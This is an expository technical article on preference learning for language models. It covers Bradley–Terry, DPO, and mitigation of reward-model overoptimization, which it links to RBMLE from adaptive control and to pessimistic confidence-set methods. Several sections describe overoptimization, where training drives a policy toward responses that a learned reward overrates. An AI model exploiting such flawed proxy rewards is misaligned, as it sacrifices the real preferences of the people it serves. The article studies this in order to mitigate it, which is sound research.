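# From Reward Confidence Sets to Penalized Likelihood: How Worst-Case Preference Learning Becomes a Single Loss

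## Background: learning from comparisons, overoptimization and direct preference optimization

In preference learning, developers adjust a language model to match human judgements about which of two answers is better. This stage usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so comparisons are relatively cheap to collect, but even a large set covers a tiny share of what a model could write. In the best-known procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same result with a single loss and no separate reward model.

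In both procedures, training can push the model towards answers that the comparisons don't cover and that the learned scores overrate. One remedy is to judge the model by the worst reward function consistent with the data. Doing this exactly takes too much computation for a language model, but since 2024 several derivations have reduced it to the DPO loss plus one extra term.

### Comparisons, rewards and a baseline

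A prompt x is the text a model receives, and a response y is the text it returns. A policy π is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, so π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training, usually the SFT model. A reward r assigns a number r(x,y) to each response. The annotators' choices depend on a true reward, which is never observed.

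To get from rewards to choices one needs a model of the annotator. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(annotator prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. For N comparisons, with yᵢ⁺ the preferred and yᵢ⁻ the rejected response to prompt xᵢ, the preference loss is the average negative log-likelihood:

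L(r) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ,yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ,yᵢ⁻)).

The reward in the chosen class with the smallest L is the maximum-likelihood reward, and in ordinary RLHF it serves as the reward model.

Bradley–Terry is a fairly strong assumption. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences fit it exactly when their log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses. For example, if a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, then a must beat c 88% of the time. If a beats c only 73% of the time, the population still ranks the responses consistently but violates the model, and a larger network cannot fix the misfit. The derivations of the single loss assume Bradley–Terry, so they cannot guard against this source of error.

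The loss L depends only on differences between rewards. Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward therefore leaves L unchanged, because both responses in each comparison gain the same amount. However, it shifts a policy's expected reward by the average of f. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, identify this shift ambiguity as an obstacle for any method that uses the size of the expected reward during fitting. It would make a worst-case method unusable, because an adversary searching for the least favourable reward could subtract a thousand from every score without changing the likelihood, and no choice of policy could prevent the resulting drop in expected reward.

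The cure is to measure each policy against a baseline policy π_base, a fixed distribution over responses:

V(π,r) = E[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)], with y drawn from π and y′ from π_base.

Here f(x) cancels again, so V depends only on quantities that comparisons can identify. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the baseline's reward in this way, and its experiments use the distribution of preferred responses in the data as the baseline. Cen and colleagues get the same effect by allowing only rewards that average zero under a fixed distribution, which they call the calibration policy. The choice of baseline determines which responses the final loss protects.

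### Overoptimization

Optimizing against a learned reward model works up to a point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens beyond that point. Human labels would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them, kept the rest for validation, and then optimized against the proxies. With further optimization, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Overoptimization is this increase in the learned reward at the expense of the true reward. Training the proxies on more comparisons improved the gold scores, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than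 chance.

The smallest example of the mechanism comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), and the numbers below come from Liu and colleagues. The example has one prompt and three possible responses.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference probability | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

The dataset holds a single comparison, in which the annotator preferred a to b. The preference loss is therefore log(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), which does not depend on r(c). The true reward (1, 0.5, 0) and the reward (1, 0.5, 5) both have a loss of about 0.47, even though the second gives the worst response, c, the highest reward by a wide margin. A policy that maximizes the second reward always answers c. With a as the baseline, that policy has V = 4 under the mistaken reward, but its true V is −1.

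(With one comparison the loss keeps falling as the gap between a and b widens, so a maximum-likelihood reward exists only if the class of rewards bounds that gap. A bound on the gap leaves r(c) as free as before.)

Real reward models are less arbitrary than this. A network scores c with the same weights that it uses for a and b, and it may extrapolate reasonably well. But optimization searches for high scores, so it tends to find the responses whose extrapolated scores are too high.

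*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support in a stylized model, where the rewards of responses are independent draws from one normal distribution. N comparisons cover at most 2N responses. Given the data, every other response has an expected reward equal to the average, so a policy has no expected gain from moving there, however high the proxy scores it. The best achievable gain then grows roughly as √min{log N, K}, where K is how far the optimizer may move from the reference policy. If K is large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that gain by about 40%. The law fitted the paper's experiments well (R² of 97% to 99%), with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 300,000 comparisons. Independence is a strong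 assumption for text, where similar responses earn similar rewards, but it isolates the situation of response c.

### The KL penalty and its exact solution

The usual guard against overoptimization is a penalty on distance from the reference policy. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] with y drawn from π, and the problem becomes

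maximize over π: E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the weight β > 0 sets how much reward a departure from the reference must earn. This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

In words: take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and divide by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. To see that nothing does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. Put this into the objective and the reference policy drops out:

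E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_r).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the maximum is at π = π_r, and the optimal value is β log Z, averaged over prompts. Adding f(x) to the reward leaves π_r unchanged and raises β log Z by f(x), so the ambiguity described earlier appears here too.

In the three-response example with β = 1, the true reward leads to the policy (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), with a true expected reward of 0.77 against 0.675 for the reference. The mistaken reward (1, 0.5, 5) leads to (0.07, 0.04, 0.88), with a true expected reward of about 0.09. The penalty softens the error somewhat, since c no longer gets all the probability, but the policy is still far worse than the reference. A larger β would help, but the policy would also learn less from the one informative comparison, because the penalty treats all departures from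 the reference alike, whether or not the data support them. Gao and colleagues found similarly at scale that the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early, with no measurable gain in gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### From the closed form to DPO

The step that made DPO possible is to read the closed form backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the rearranged equation

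r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome quantity is Z, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But Z depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry ignores anything that depends only on the prompt. The first term alone, β log(π/π_ref), therefore does all the work of a reward, and it bears the name implicit reward. Substituting it into the preference loss gives the DPO loss:

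L(β log(π/π_ref)) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ( β log[π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)] − β log[π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)] ).

This is still L, with the reward now written in terms of the policy. Training needs only the probabilities of the responses in the dataset, with no sampling from the model and no reinforcement learning. The substitution does not narrow the choice of rewards, provided that π can be any distribution. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that any reward can be shifted by a function of the prompt so that Z = 1, and the shifted reward then has the form β log(π/π_ref). In their test on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained by PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

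### What the DPO loss leaves open

An exact change of variables also carries over whatever the original loss failed to settle. In the three-response example a and b have the same reference probability, so the DPO loss comes down to

log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β).

The loss reaches its lower limit of zero whenever π(b) = 0 and π(a) is positive. The policies (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.1, 0, 0.9) all do this, and c can have any probability below one. With β = 1, the implicit rewards for the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5) are 0.11 for a and 1.61 for c, so it corresponds to a reward model that ranks the worst response first. This is overoptimization again, but now the reward model and the policy are the same object.

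The KL penalty that the derivation starts from does not prevent this. The change of variables uses the penalty, and the resulting loss has no term that compares π(c) with its reference value of 0.1. Changing β rescales the exponent but does not change the set of minimizers.

The example is extreme because it has only one comparison, but more labels on the same pair would not help. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, consider two annotators, one who prefers a to b and one who prefers b to a. With equal reference probabilities, the loss is then minimized whenever π(a)/π(b) is one, whatever the pair's total probability. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the general phenomenon likelihood underdetermination. Adding the same constant to the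 log-probabilities of both responses in a pair leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Training can therefore lower the probability of the preferred response, as long as that of the rejected one falls faster, and the lost probability goes to other responses.

Even if the loss does not distinguish good minimizers from bad ones, training may not reach a bad one, because the optimizer and the architecture also affect the result. Experiments suggest that it often does. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, and in one case DPO raised a response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that response was absent from the comparisons. At larger scale, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β. Win rates rose and then fell as the models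 moved away from the reference, much as in the earlier work with explicit reward models. With a weak penalty, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

In the same experiments, win rates at first improved while the probability of preferred responses fell. Some fall is expected when the reference policy was itself fine-tuned on those responses, since almost any movement away from it makes them less likely. A drop in likelihood is therefore a poor warning sign on its own. It matters which responses gain the lost probability, and the DPO loss does not control that.

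In the three-response example, a cautious policy always answers a. If a is the baseline, this policy has V = 0 under every reward, whereas a policy that puts weight on c might do very badly because the data allow r(c) to be very low. The general method considers all rewards whose preference loss is close to the minimum (the confidence set). It finds the lowest V(π,r) over this set for each policy, then picks the policy for which that lowest value is highest. With a language model, this requires a new search over reward models for every candidate policy, and Cen and colleagues note that confidence sets for large neural networks are extremely hard to construct. The problem is therefore how to act on the worst plausible reward without solving one optimization problem inside another.

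## 1979–2023: fitting a model by likelihood plus the reward it promises

One way to avoid the nested problem is to drop the confidence set and score each reward model by a single number that combines its likelihood with the value it implies. Researchers in adaptive control devised such a criterion about four decades before anyone applied it to language models, but their value term had the opposite sign. Their controllers were not optimistic enough, so the criterion favoured models under which a high reward was possible.

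### A wrong model that the controller never exposes

Adaptive control is the study of controllers that learn how a system behaves while they run it. Suppose the system has finitely many states. In state i the controller takes an action u and receives a known reward, and the system moves to state j with probability p(j | i, u, θ). The parameter θ is unknown but belongs to a known finite set, so each θ is one candidate model. Here, a policy φ is a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state, and J(φ,θ) is its long-run average reward if θ is true. Let φ_θ be the best policy under θ, and let J(θ) = J(φ_θ,θ) be its average reward.

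The natural strategy is to compute the maximum-likelihood model from the history so far, take the action that would be best if that model were true, and repeat. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. It finds the best policy if any two models make different predictions for every action in every state, but Mete, Singh and Kumar call that condition very restrictive in their 2022 retrospective, *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning*.

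Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, worked out what happens without it. The estimate converges to some model θ′ that satisfies

p(j | i, φ_θ′(i), θ′) = p(j | i, φ_θ′(i), θ*) for all i and j,

where θ* is the true model. In words, θ′ gives the right transition probabilities for the actions that the controller takes when it believes θ′. For the actions it has stopped taking, θ′ may be wrong.

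An example with two slot machines shows the problem. Machine A pays 1 with probability 0.5 under both candidate models. Machine B pays 1 with probability 0.8 under the first model, which is true, and 0.2 under the second. The controller tries B once and gets nothing, an outcome with probability 0.2 under the true model and 0.8 under the false one. The false model now has four times the likelihood of the true one, so the controller adopts it and switches to A, the better machine under that model. Both models predict the same payouts from A, so no later observation changes the ratio. The controller plays A forever and earns an average of 0.5 per round instead of 0.8.

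### The remedy of 1982

The error in this example has a direction, and it is the same in general:

J(θ′) = J(φ_θ′, θ′) = J(φ_θ′, θ*) ≤ J(θ*).

The first equality defines J(θ′). The second holds because the two models agree on every transition that φ_θ′ produces, and therefore on its average reward. The inequality holds because φ_θ′ need not be the best policy for the true system. Certainty equivalence can therefore settle on a model that underestimates the attainable reward, but never on one that overestimates it.

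Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, countered this bias with a bias in the other direction. They stated the problem in costs. In terms of rewards, the controller chooses at each time t the model that maximizes

α(t) J(θ) + (log-likelihood of the history under θ),

and then acts as φ_θ prescribes. The method later took the name reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation (RBMLE). The weight α(t) must satisfy two conditions: it grows without bound, and α(t)/t tends to zero.

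The first condition lets a stuck controller recover. After the unlucky pull of B, the false model leads by log 4 ≈ 1.39 in log-likelihood, but the maximum expected reward is 0.3 higher per round under the true model. The controller returns to B once 0.3 α(t) exceeds 1.39. If α(t) = √t, this happens in round 22. A constant weight of 4 would never be enough. Any bounded weight can fail, because a run of bad luck can produce a lead of any finite size.

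The second condition limits the harm from mistaken optimism. Suppose B really pays with probability 0.2. The controller plays B whenever the bias, 0.3 α(t), exceeds the true model's log-likelihood lead, and each pull of B adds 0.83 to that lead on average. After t rounds it has pulled B about 0.3 α(t)/0.83 ≈ 0.36 α(t) times. If α(t) = t, that is 36% of all rounds, however long the controller runs. If α(t) = √t, it is about 36 of the first 10,000 rounds, and the share keeps shrinking.

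The proof is similar. Because α(t)/t tends to zero, the likelihood still dominates in the long run, so the predictions still match for the actions taken and J(θ′) ≤ J(θ*) as before. Because α(t) grows without bound, J(θ′) ≥ J(θ*). Both inequalities can hold only if φ_θ′ is optimal for the true system. The model itself may still be wrong. If two models differ only in how bad the worse machine is, they have the same optimal reward and the controller may never distinguish them, but this doesn't reduce the reward it earns.

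Kumar and Becker's guarantee concerns the average reward over an infinite run, so a controller could perform badly for its first million rounds and still meet it. Regret, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always acting optimally, is a stricter measure. The guarantee implies only that regret grows more slowly than T. According to Mete and colleagues, researchers began to analyse the regret of RBMLE only in 2019, long after regret had become the usual criterion.

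### Bandits and the squared bonus

The revival began with multi-armed bandits, which generalize the slot-machine problem to any number of machines, or arms. Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*, showed that for normally distributed rewards RBMLE comes down to a simple rule. For an arm with n pulls so far, compute

average reward so far + α(t)/(2n),

and pull the arm with the highest total. The standard alternative, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, adds √(2 log t / n) instead.

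With α(t) = C log t, the regret of RBMLE grows like log T, which is the best possible order. The proof requires C to be at least 256σ²/Δ, where σ² bounds the variance of the rewards and Δ is the gap between the two best arms. Since Δ isn't known in advance, the algorithm estimates it during the run and caps C at √(log t). In the experiments with ten arms, σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the cap never rose above 3.4, while the proof requires 25,600. The regret bound for the adaptive version applies only after the cap passes an even larger threshold, which takes a number of rounds about forty billion digits long. The theory therefore explains very little of RBMLE's performance in the experiments, where over 100,000 rounds it matched or slightly beat the best of about a dozen competitors. Its closest rivals were two forms of information-directed sampling, which weigh the expected loss from each pull against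 the information it yields. With 70 arms, they took up to a few tenths of a second per decision, while RBMLE took a few ten-thousandths.

Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, moved to a setting where arms share information. Each arm has a known feature vector x, and its expected reward is θᵀx for an unknown vector θ. They used a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance 1 and a small penalty (λ/2)θᵀθ. Let θ̂ be the resulting least-squares estimate, and let M be λI plus the sum of xₛxₛᵀ over past pulls. Up to a constant, the penalized log-likelihood of θ is −½(θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂), so RBMLE maximizes over θ

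α max_x θᵀx − ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂).

Two maxima can trade places, so it is enough to solve the problem for each arm and then compare the arms. For a given arm, write δ = θ − θ̂ and complete the square:

αθᵀx − ½δᵀMδ = αθ̂ᵀx + (α²/2)xᵀM⁻¹x − ½(δ − αM⁻¹x)ᵀM(δ − αM⁻¹x).

The last term is never positive, and it vanishes at δ = αM⁻¹x. Dividing what remains by α gives the index of the arm:

θ̂ᵀx + (α/2)‖x‖², with ‖x‖² = xᵀM⁻¹x.

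The norm ‖x‖ measures how uncertain the arm's estimated reward is. If an arm shares no features with the others and its x has Euclidean length one, ‖x‖² is about 1/n after n pulls, which recovers the bonus α/(2n).

The corresponding confidence-bound rule, LinUCB, scores an arm by θ̂ᵀx + γ‖x‖, without squaring the norm. Its bonus is the most the estimated reward can rise while θ stays inside a confidence set, so a constraint on the likelihood gives the norm and a penalty gives its square. In round 10,000, with α = √t = 100 and γ = 1, an arm with 100 pulls gets a bonus of 0.5 from RBMLE and 0.1 from LinUCB. The two bonuses are equal at about 2,500 pulls. Beyond that RBMLE gives the smaller bonus, so squaring the norm concentrates exploration on the arms the learner knows least about.

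The regret bound shows how fast α should grow. Up to factors that depend on the dimension and log T, the bound is the sum of Σ 1/α(t), √T and α(T). The first term is large if α grows too slowly, and the last is large if α grows too fast. Setting α(t) = √t makes all three terms of order √T, which gives a regret bound of order √T log T, matching the best bound for LinUCB. This holds for any noise with tails no heavier than Gaussian.

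Hung and colleagues compared the rules on synthetic problems with ten arms and three features, over 30,000 rounds and 50 trials. The table gives total regret on one of these problems. The computation times come from a separate test with 200 arms and 300 features. GPUCB-Tuned is a confidence-bound rule whose constant the experimenters tuned for the best result, and VIDS is a form of information-directed sampling.

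| Method | Mean regret | Median | 95th percentile | Milliseconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBMLE | 186 | 179 | 275 | 4.5 |
| LinUCB | 541 | 15 | 3,047 | 5.0 |
| GPUCB-Tuned | 90 | 79 | 198 | 5.0 |
| VIDS | 1,220 | 45 | 940 | 287 |

RBMLE lost less than LinUCB on average, but in a typical run LinUCB lost less than a tenth as much as RBMLE, because it had found the right arm and stopped exploring early. In a minority of runs LinUCB settled on the wrong arm and stayed there, much like the controller with the two slot machines. The mean for VIDS is above its 95th percentile, so one or two runs out of 50 must account for most of it. RBMLE explores more in every run and almost never gets stuck. The comparison somewhat disadvantages LinUCB, because its γ was fixed at 1. In the theory, γ grows slowly with time, which would probably have improved some of the bad runs.

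RBMLE takes little computation in these cases because the maximization over θ has a closed form. In a system with states, computing J(θ) requires solving a planning problem, and the controller has to do this for each model it considers in its search. Mete and colleagues report logarithmic regret for systems with finitely many states and actions. In their simulation with 20 states and 20 actions, RBMLE had clearly lower regret than a confidence-bound method and Thompson sampling, which acts on models drawn at random from the posterior. But the search procedure was not guaranteed to find the best θ, and they list efficient computation as an open problem.

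### Maximize to Explore

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, took the idea to general function classes, including neural networks. The paper appeared a year before several of the same researchers wrote *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. The learner goes through K episodes of H steps each. A hypothesis f describes the environment, and V_f is the highest expected return that any policy could earn if f were true. Before episode k, the learner picks the hypothesis that maximizes

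V_f − η′ · (total loss of f on the first k − 1 episodes),

and takes the best policy under that hypothesis as its current answer. The loss can be the negative log-likelihood of the observed transitions. Alternatively f can be a value function, and the loss then measures how badly its values for successive states fit the observed rewards.

Here η′ is the coefficient on the loss, which the paper calls η. Dividing the objective by η′(k − 1) moves the coefficient to the value without changing the maximizer. The learner then maximizes ηV_f minus the average loss per episode, with η = 1/(η′(k − 1)). The same rescaling gives RBMLE η = α(t)/t. Kumar and Becker's two conditions then require η to tend to zero, but more slowly than 1/t. The bandit choice α(t) = √t gives η = 1/√t. *Maximize to Explore* sets η′ proportional to 1/√K, so by the last episode η is also of order 1/√K.

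The regret analysis rests on three assumptions:

- Realizability: the class of hypotheses contains the true one, f*.
- Generalization: a hypothesis that mispredicts past episodes has a correspondingly higher total loss than f*, up to an error c = H log(HK/δ) + log(number of hypotheses). The paper proves this for both kinds of loss, with probability 1 − δ.
- A finite "generalized eluder coefficient" d, which limits how far hypotheses that predict past episodes well can still overstate the return of their own policies.

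With the likelihood loss and η′ = √(d/(cK)), regret is at most a constant times √(dcK).

The proof splits the regret of episode k into two parts: V_f* − V_f_k, where f_k is the hypothesis chosen in that episode, and the amount by which V_f_k exceeds what the policy actually earns. Because the learner chose f_k when it could have chosen f*, the first part is at most η′ times the difference in total loss between f* and f_k. By the generalization assumption, this is at most η′c minus a multiple of f_k's past prediction errors. The eluder coefficient bounds the second part, summed over episodes, by the same prediction errors plus a term of order d/η′. The errors cancel, which leaves about η′cK + d/η′, and the stated η′ balances these two terms. The proof doesn't construct a confidence set, but it does need f* to be in the class because the first bound relies on the learner having been able to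 choose it.

Liu and colleagues say their objective is not the Lagrangian dual of a search within a confidence set, because they fix η′ before seeing any data and never adjust it in an inner loop. They also say it differs from the 1982 method, which they read as estimating the model and optimizing the policy separately. But in the form that Kumar and his later co-authors give, J(θ) already includes the best policy for θ, and the two objectives look alike. Liu and colleagues' clearer advance is a finite-time bound that covers much richer classes of models.

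For the experiments, the researchers added the value term to two existing algorithms, TD3, which learns a value function, and MBPO, which learns a model of the environment. The tasks came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot-like bodies, and in the hardest ones the agent earned a reward only when it reached a target speed or position. TD3 failed on many of these, and adding the term improved it considerably. The model-based version also beat MBPO by a steady margin. This comparison is more informative because the two differ only in the value term in the model update. The results are learning curves averaged over five random seeds, which is few for this kind of task. In the value-based version, the term alone risked making training unstable, so the researchers subtracted the value of a uniformly random policy from it. Preference learning subtracts the value of a baseline policy in the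 same way, but for a different reason.

### The change of sign

All of these methods favour models with a high promised value. This is safe because the learner tries the options it overrates, and the new data correct the mistake. It avoids options it underrates, so those mistakes can last. With a fixed set of comparisons, overrating is the more dangerous error because it leads to overoptimization and there are no new comparisons to correct it.

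In the three-response example, the mistaken reward (1, 0.5, 5) gives c a 98% chance of beating a, while the true reward gives it 27%. If an annotator compared the two and chose a, the log-likelihood of the mistaken reward would fall by 4.0 and that of the true reward by only 0.3. An optimistic learner that can request such comparisons would therefore probably reject the mistaken reward after one or two. If it has only the comparison of a and b, it will keep the mistaken reward, which optimism also makes it more likely to choose.

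An online learner should therefore minimize L − ηV, and a learner with fixed data should minimize L + ηV. Among rewards that fit the data about equally well, the second rule favors one under which the policy can gain little. Cen and colleagues later used both signs for preference learning in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. The plus sign also makes the mathematics harder. The online learner maximizes over both models and policies, and the order of two maximizations does not affect the result, which is why the bandit rule could treat one arm at a time. With fixed data, the policy is chosen to maximize the value and the reward is chosen to minimize it, so the order can matter.

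## 2021–2023: the worst reward in a likelihood confidence set

Researchers first solved the pessimistic problem with a hard constraint on the likelihood in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed log of states, actions and next states and cannot collect more. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) assumes that the learner knows the reward but not the transitions, which describe how the system responds to each action. The method keeps every transition model that fits the log nearly as well as the best-fitting one, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

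The long version of their paper defines "nearly as well" in two ways. The first limits the squared total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between a model's predictions and those of the maximum-likelihood model, averaged over the logged transitions. The second requires a model's average log-likelihood to be within a radius of the maximum. For K candidate models, n logged transitions and failure probability δ, a radius of c log(K/δ)/n gives the same guarantee in both cases, where c is a constant that may differ between formulas. The likelihood version is usually easier to compute, and the later derivations relax the corresponding confidence set for rewards.

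### The confidence set for rewards

With a language model, the transitions are no mystery, because each token simply extends the response. The unknown is the reward. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put the confidence set on the reward and used comparisons as the evidence. They compare trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, and a response is one such sequence. In the notation used so far, their method is

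choose π̂ to maximize min V(π,r), where the minimum runs over all r in the class with L(r) ≤ min L + ζ.

They state the constraint for the summed log-likelihood, with radius c log(K/δ). Dividing by N converts it to the average:

ζ = c log(K/δ)/N.

The summed radius hardly changes as comparisons accumulate, so ζ shrinks roughly like 1/N. K is a bracketing number, a type of covering number, which measures the size of an infinite class by how many small pieces it takes to cover it. Each piece consists of all rewards whose preference probabilities lie between a lower and an upper bound about 1/N apart. For a finite class, K is at most the number of rewards, and for rewards linear in d features, log K grows like d log N.

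Zhan and colleagues call the baseline policy π_base a reference distribution. It can be any known distribution, but they recommend the one that generated one side of the comparisons. It is unrelated to the reference policy in the KL penalty, since their method has no KL penalty.

The three-response example shows what the radius does. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 5 and the baseline answers a or b with equal probability. The only comparison favoured a, so the maximum-likelihood reward for a is 5 higher than for b. The true difference is 0.5, so the true V of always answering a is 0.25.

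| Radius ζ | Smallest lead of a over b in the set | Lowest V of always answering a | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | always a |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.21 | always a |
| 1 | −0.55 | −0.28 | a or b with equal probability |

With ζ = 0.1, the set excludes the true reward, and the worst case is far too optimistic. With ζ = 0.5, the set includes the true reward, and 0.21 is a valid lower bound on 0.25. With ζ = 1, the set also includes rewards that rank b above a, so the method learns nothing from the comparison and copies the baseline. Response c gets no probability in any row, because every radius allows r(c) = 0 while a and b have rewards of up to 5.

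### The proof, step by step

The guarantee requires the true reward r* to be in the set. For a finite class of K rewards, the proof compares each reward r with r* through the ratio of the probabilities they give to the N observed choices, with r* in the denominator. If the choices come from r*, this ratio has an expected value of 1, because the probabilities under r sum to one. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that this happens for any of the K rewards is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, even the maximum-likelihood reward beats r* by no more than log(K/δ) in summed log-likelihood, and r* lies in the set. For a million rewards, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, log(K/δ) is 16.8 and ζ is 0.0017. For infinite classes, the argument uses the brackets, which raise the expected ratio from 1 to at most e. Both arguments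 assume realizability.

Zhan and colleagues next use a known result on likelihood estimation, which holds for all rewards in the class at once, to turn closeness in likelihood into closeness in predictions. It implies that for every r in the set, the squared distance between the preference probabilities under r and r*, averaged over new pairs from the same source as the data, is at most c log(K/δ)/N.

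Getting from probabilities back to rewards is expensive. A reward gap of 5 gives the better response a 99.3% chance of winning and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%, so a small error in the probability can hide a large error in the gap. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, the error in a gap is at most κ times the error in the probability, where κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of σ between −R and R:

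κ = e^R + 2 + e^(−R).

This is about 5 for R = 1, 150 for R = 5 and 22,000 for R = 10. Write Δr for r(x,y) − r(x,y′), the difference between the rewards of two responses. Then every r in the set satisfies

E_data[(Δr* − Δr)²] ≤ c κ² log(K/δ)/N.

So far the bound concerns only pairs like those in the dataset. To carry it over to a target policy π, Zhan and colleagues define a coverage coefficient:

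C(π) is the largest value of [V(π,r*) − V(π,r)] / √E_data[(Δr* − Δr)²] over all r in the class, or zero if that value is negative.

The numerator is the amount by which r underrates π relative to the baseline, and the denominator is the typical error of r on the data. Rewards that overrate π don't matter here, because the method only has to avoid underrating a good policy too much.

The rest is a chain of three inequalities, which Uehara and Sun had already used for transition models. All minima are over the confidence set:

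V(π̂,r*) ≥ min V(π̂,r) ≥ min V(π,r) ≥ V(π,r*) − C(π) κ √(c log(K/δ)/N).

The first holds because r* is in the set, the second because π̂ has the highest minimum of all policies, and the third by the definition of C(π) and the bound on the data. With probability 1 − δ, then, the learned policy falls short of π by at most

C(π) κ √(c log(K/δ)/N),

and it takes four times as many comparisons to halve this bound. The coverage of π̂ itself appears nowhere. If one simply maximized the maximum-likelihood reward, the bound would need another term for how much that reward overrates the policy it selects, and overoptimization occurs because this term can be very large.

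### What coverage requires of long responses

In the three-response example, always answering a has C = 1/2. Always answering c has infinite C, because some rewards match the true gap between a and b exactly and still underrate c relative to both. The guarantee therefore covers a but not c, and one comparison of a and b could not support more than that. The baseline has C = 0 by definition, so with probability 1 − δ the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline, whatever the number of comparisons. This is a good reason to choose a baseline that already gives decent answers.

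Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately is not enough when annotators judge whole trajectories. In their construction, a response has two tokens, each A or B, and the data contain only AB and BA, so both tokens appear in both positions. One candidate reward gives 1 for each A, and another gives 1 for each B. Both rewards give AB and BA a total of 1, so the annotators choose at random in either case and no number of comparisons can tell the rewards apart. But AA is worth 2 under the first reward and 0 under the second, and BB the reverse. Any policy therefore falls at least 1 short of the best response under at least one of the two rewards.

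If the baseline is the distribution that generated one response in each comparison, C(π) is at most the square root of the largest ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under the distribution that generated the other response. This ratio multiplies across tokens, so a policy that makes every token of a 500-token answer 10% more likely than that distribution does has a ratio of about 5 × 10²⁰ for that answer. C(π) can be much smaller than this bound if the reward class is restrictive. With linear rewards, for example, the comparisons only need to vary in the feature directions that separate π from the baseline. How far a neural reward model generalizes in this way is an empirical question, so for language models the theorem is better evidence of how the error scales than of how large it is.

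### The cost of the inner minimum

The method must search for the worst reward again whenever the policy changes. In the example with ζ = 0.5, a's reward exceeds b's by 0.42 under the worst reward for always answering a, but by 5 under the worst reward for always answering b. With a neural reward model, each search is a constrained training run. The constraint depends on the average loss over all N comparisons, so checking whether a reward belongs to the set takes a pass through the data. It also depends on the minimum of L, which takes a separate training run to approximate.

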